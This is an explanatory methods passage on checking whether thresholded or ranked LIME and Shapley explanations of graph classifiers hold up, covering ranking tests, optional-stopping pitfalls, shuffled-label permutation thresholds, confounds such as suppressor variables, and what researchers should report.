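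One procedure tests the ranks from the top down and stops at the first one it can't verify. Another ignores the order and checks whether every member of the top K is ahead of every edge outside it. For the ring classifier and K = 6, the weakest ring edge in a run with 1,000 samples typically scores about 0.022 and the strongest irrelevant edge 0.017. The p-value is above 0.6, so the test would not verify the set. With 5,000 samples, the two scores are about 0.027 and 0.008, and the test would verify it easily. At the 5% level, a top-ten list would fail in at least 95% of runs at any sample size, because its last places go to edges whose true coefficients are all 0. The user could take this failure as a warning that the list is too long.

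Goldwasser and Hooker tested their methods on five tabular datasets, with 30 inputs each and 50 runs per input. Most experiments used Shapley values. On a credit dataset, they could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level. For LIME, they adapted Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME, which compares only the top two candidates at each step and does not correct for the others. Because LIME selects features one at a time and S-LIME tests each step, they divided the permitted error rate by K. The highest error rate for any input was 8%, in a setting that allowed 20%. On two of the five datasets, the method never verified a complete top five. They suggest that an ordinary least-squares fit would not need this correction. If so, LIME users who fit all of a graph's edges at once could apply the original tests directly.

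They also warn against drawing more samples until a test succeeds. A user who tests an irrelevant edge at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first success, will report the edge as relevant about 14% of the time. Their solutions include using a stricter test that remains valid however often the user checks, and discarding the samples behind a failed comparison and drawing fresh ones.

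If a ranking passes the verification test, more sampling would probably give the same list. If the network has learned an accidental pattern, the list will include that pattern and still pass the test.

### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

To find out what a classifier can pick up by accident, researchers can shuffle the labels at random, retrain the classifier and explain the new one. The shuffled labels have no relation to the graphs, so any regions that pass the threshold are false. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used a version of this check on image classifiers. The researchers trained networks on shuffled labels to more than 95% accuracy on the training images, which is possible only by memorising the labels, and compared the explanations with those for properly trained networks on the same test images. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) extends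 such checks to graphs. It says that an explanation should change when the mechanism behind the prediction does, and that this is necessary but not sufficient for the explanation to be faithful.

One shuffled classifier is enough to see whether the explanations change, but setting a threshold takes many. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) shows how to do this for a model's accuracy. The researchers shuffled the outcomes 200 times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the tuning of the model. The p-value is

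p = (b + 1) / (M + 1)

where M is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffled runs that did at least as well as the real one. With M = 200, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or 0.005.

The whole analysis should be repeated for each shuffle because any step that uses the labels can leak information. In the stroke study, one such step is the standardisation, which uses the mean and standard deviation of the controls. Both would have to be recalculated from the new "controls" in each shuffled run.

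The same approach could replace the threshold of 0.02. For each shuffled run, the researchers would record the largest value among the 100 regions. The new threshold would be the 95th percentile of these maxima, so the chance that any region exceeds it by accident would be about 5%. This corrects for the number of regions even if their errors are correlated. In the hypothetical example with a shared error of 0.015, the threshold would be about 0.05. Testing each region separately with a Bonferroni correction would require at least 1,999 shuffles, because a region's p-value would have to be 0.0005 or lower.

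With 200 shuffles, 130 people and 5,000 samples per explanation, the classifier has to run 130 million times. Explaining a random subset of people would reduce this, but the real analysis would have to use the same number of people. Researchers should also check that the outputs of the shuffled classifiers vary about as much as those of the real one. A forest with shallow trees can't memorise random labels, so its outputs may hardly vary. Its LIME coefficients would then be small and the threshold too low.

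Shuffling also tests whether the classifier has learned anything worth explaining. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied this test to models that distinguish Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia using recordings of brain activity. One model had an AUC of 0.687 and a p-value of 0.02, since only one of 100 shuffled runs did as well. Another had an AUC of 0.670, but nine shuffled runs matched or beat it, for a p-value of 0.10. The two AUCs are almost the same, and both are close to the stroke classifier's. In a small dataset, an AUC of this size can be strong or weak evidence that a model has learned something, depending on the data and the model.

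Some false findings also pass this check. If the controls are younger than the patients, a classifier may detect age, and the real map would then exceed the threshold because shuffling the labels removes the age difference along with the effect of stroke. False findings can also come from suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the label but help a model remove noise from a variable that is related to it. A connection might reflect only head movement, for example, and a classifier could use it to correct a second connection that stroke affects. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can give suppressors non-zero importance. This describes the classifier correctly, but a neurologist who takes the connection for a sign of stroke would be mistaken.

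The larger datasets that Ciezobka and colleagues call for would help most with accidental patterns. With ten times as many patients and controls, the largest chance difference among 9,900 unrelated connections would fall from about 0.87 to 0.28 standard deviations. Data from another hospital would also help detect patterns caused by a single scanner.

### Reporting a threshold

Researchers who report a thresholded explanation should give the cut-off, how they chose it, and whether they chose it before seeing the results. They should also give the number of edges or regions they tested, the standard errors, and how many of the reported items they would expect by chance. If they left out any people or coefficients, they should say how many and why. Publishing the full table of coefficients takes little effort and lets others apply a different cut-off.

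Another simple check is to show the list at half and at double the chosen cut-off. In the ring example, lowering the cut-off from 0.02 to 0.01 lengthens the list from about six edges to eleven or twelve, and on average fewer than one of the added edges is real. With 5,000 samples, the same change leaves the list almost unchanged. For a fixed count such as the top ten, the corresponding check is to divide the gap between the tenth and eleventh coefficients by the standard error of that gap.

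Researchers should claim only what their checks support. Reruns or a ranking test can support the claim that more sampling would probably give the same edges for this classifier. To say that a connection distinguishes stroke patients from healthy people, researchers need at least a comparison with shuffled labels, and preferably the same result in new patients.
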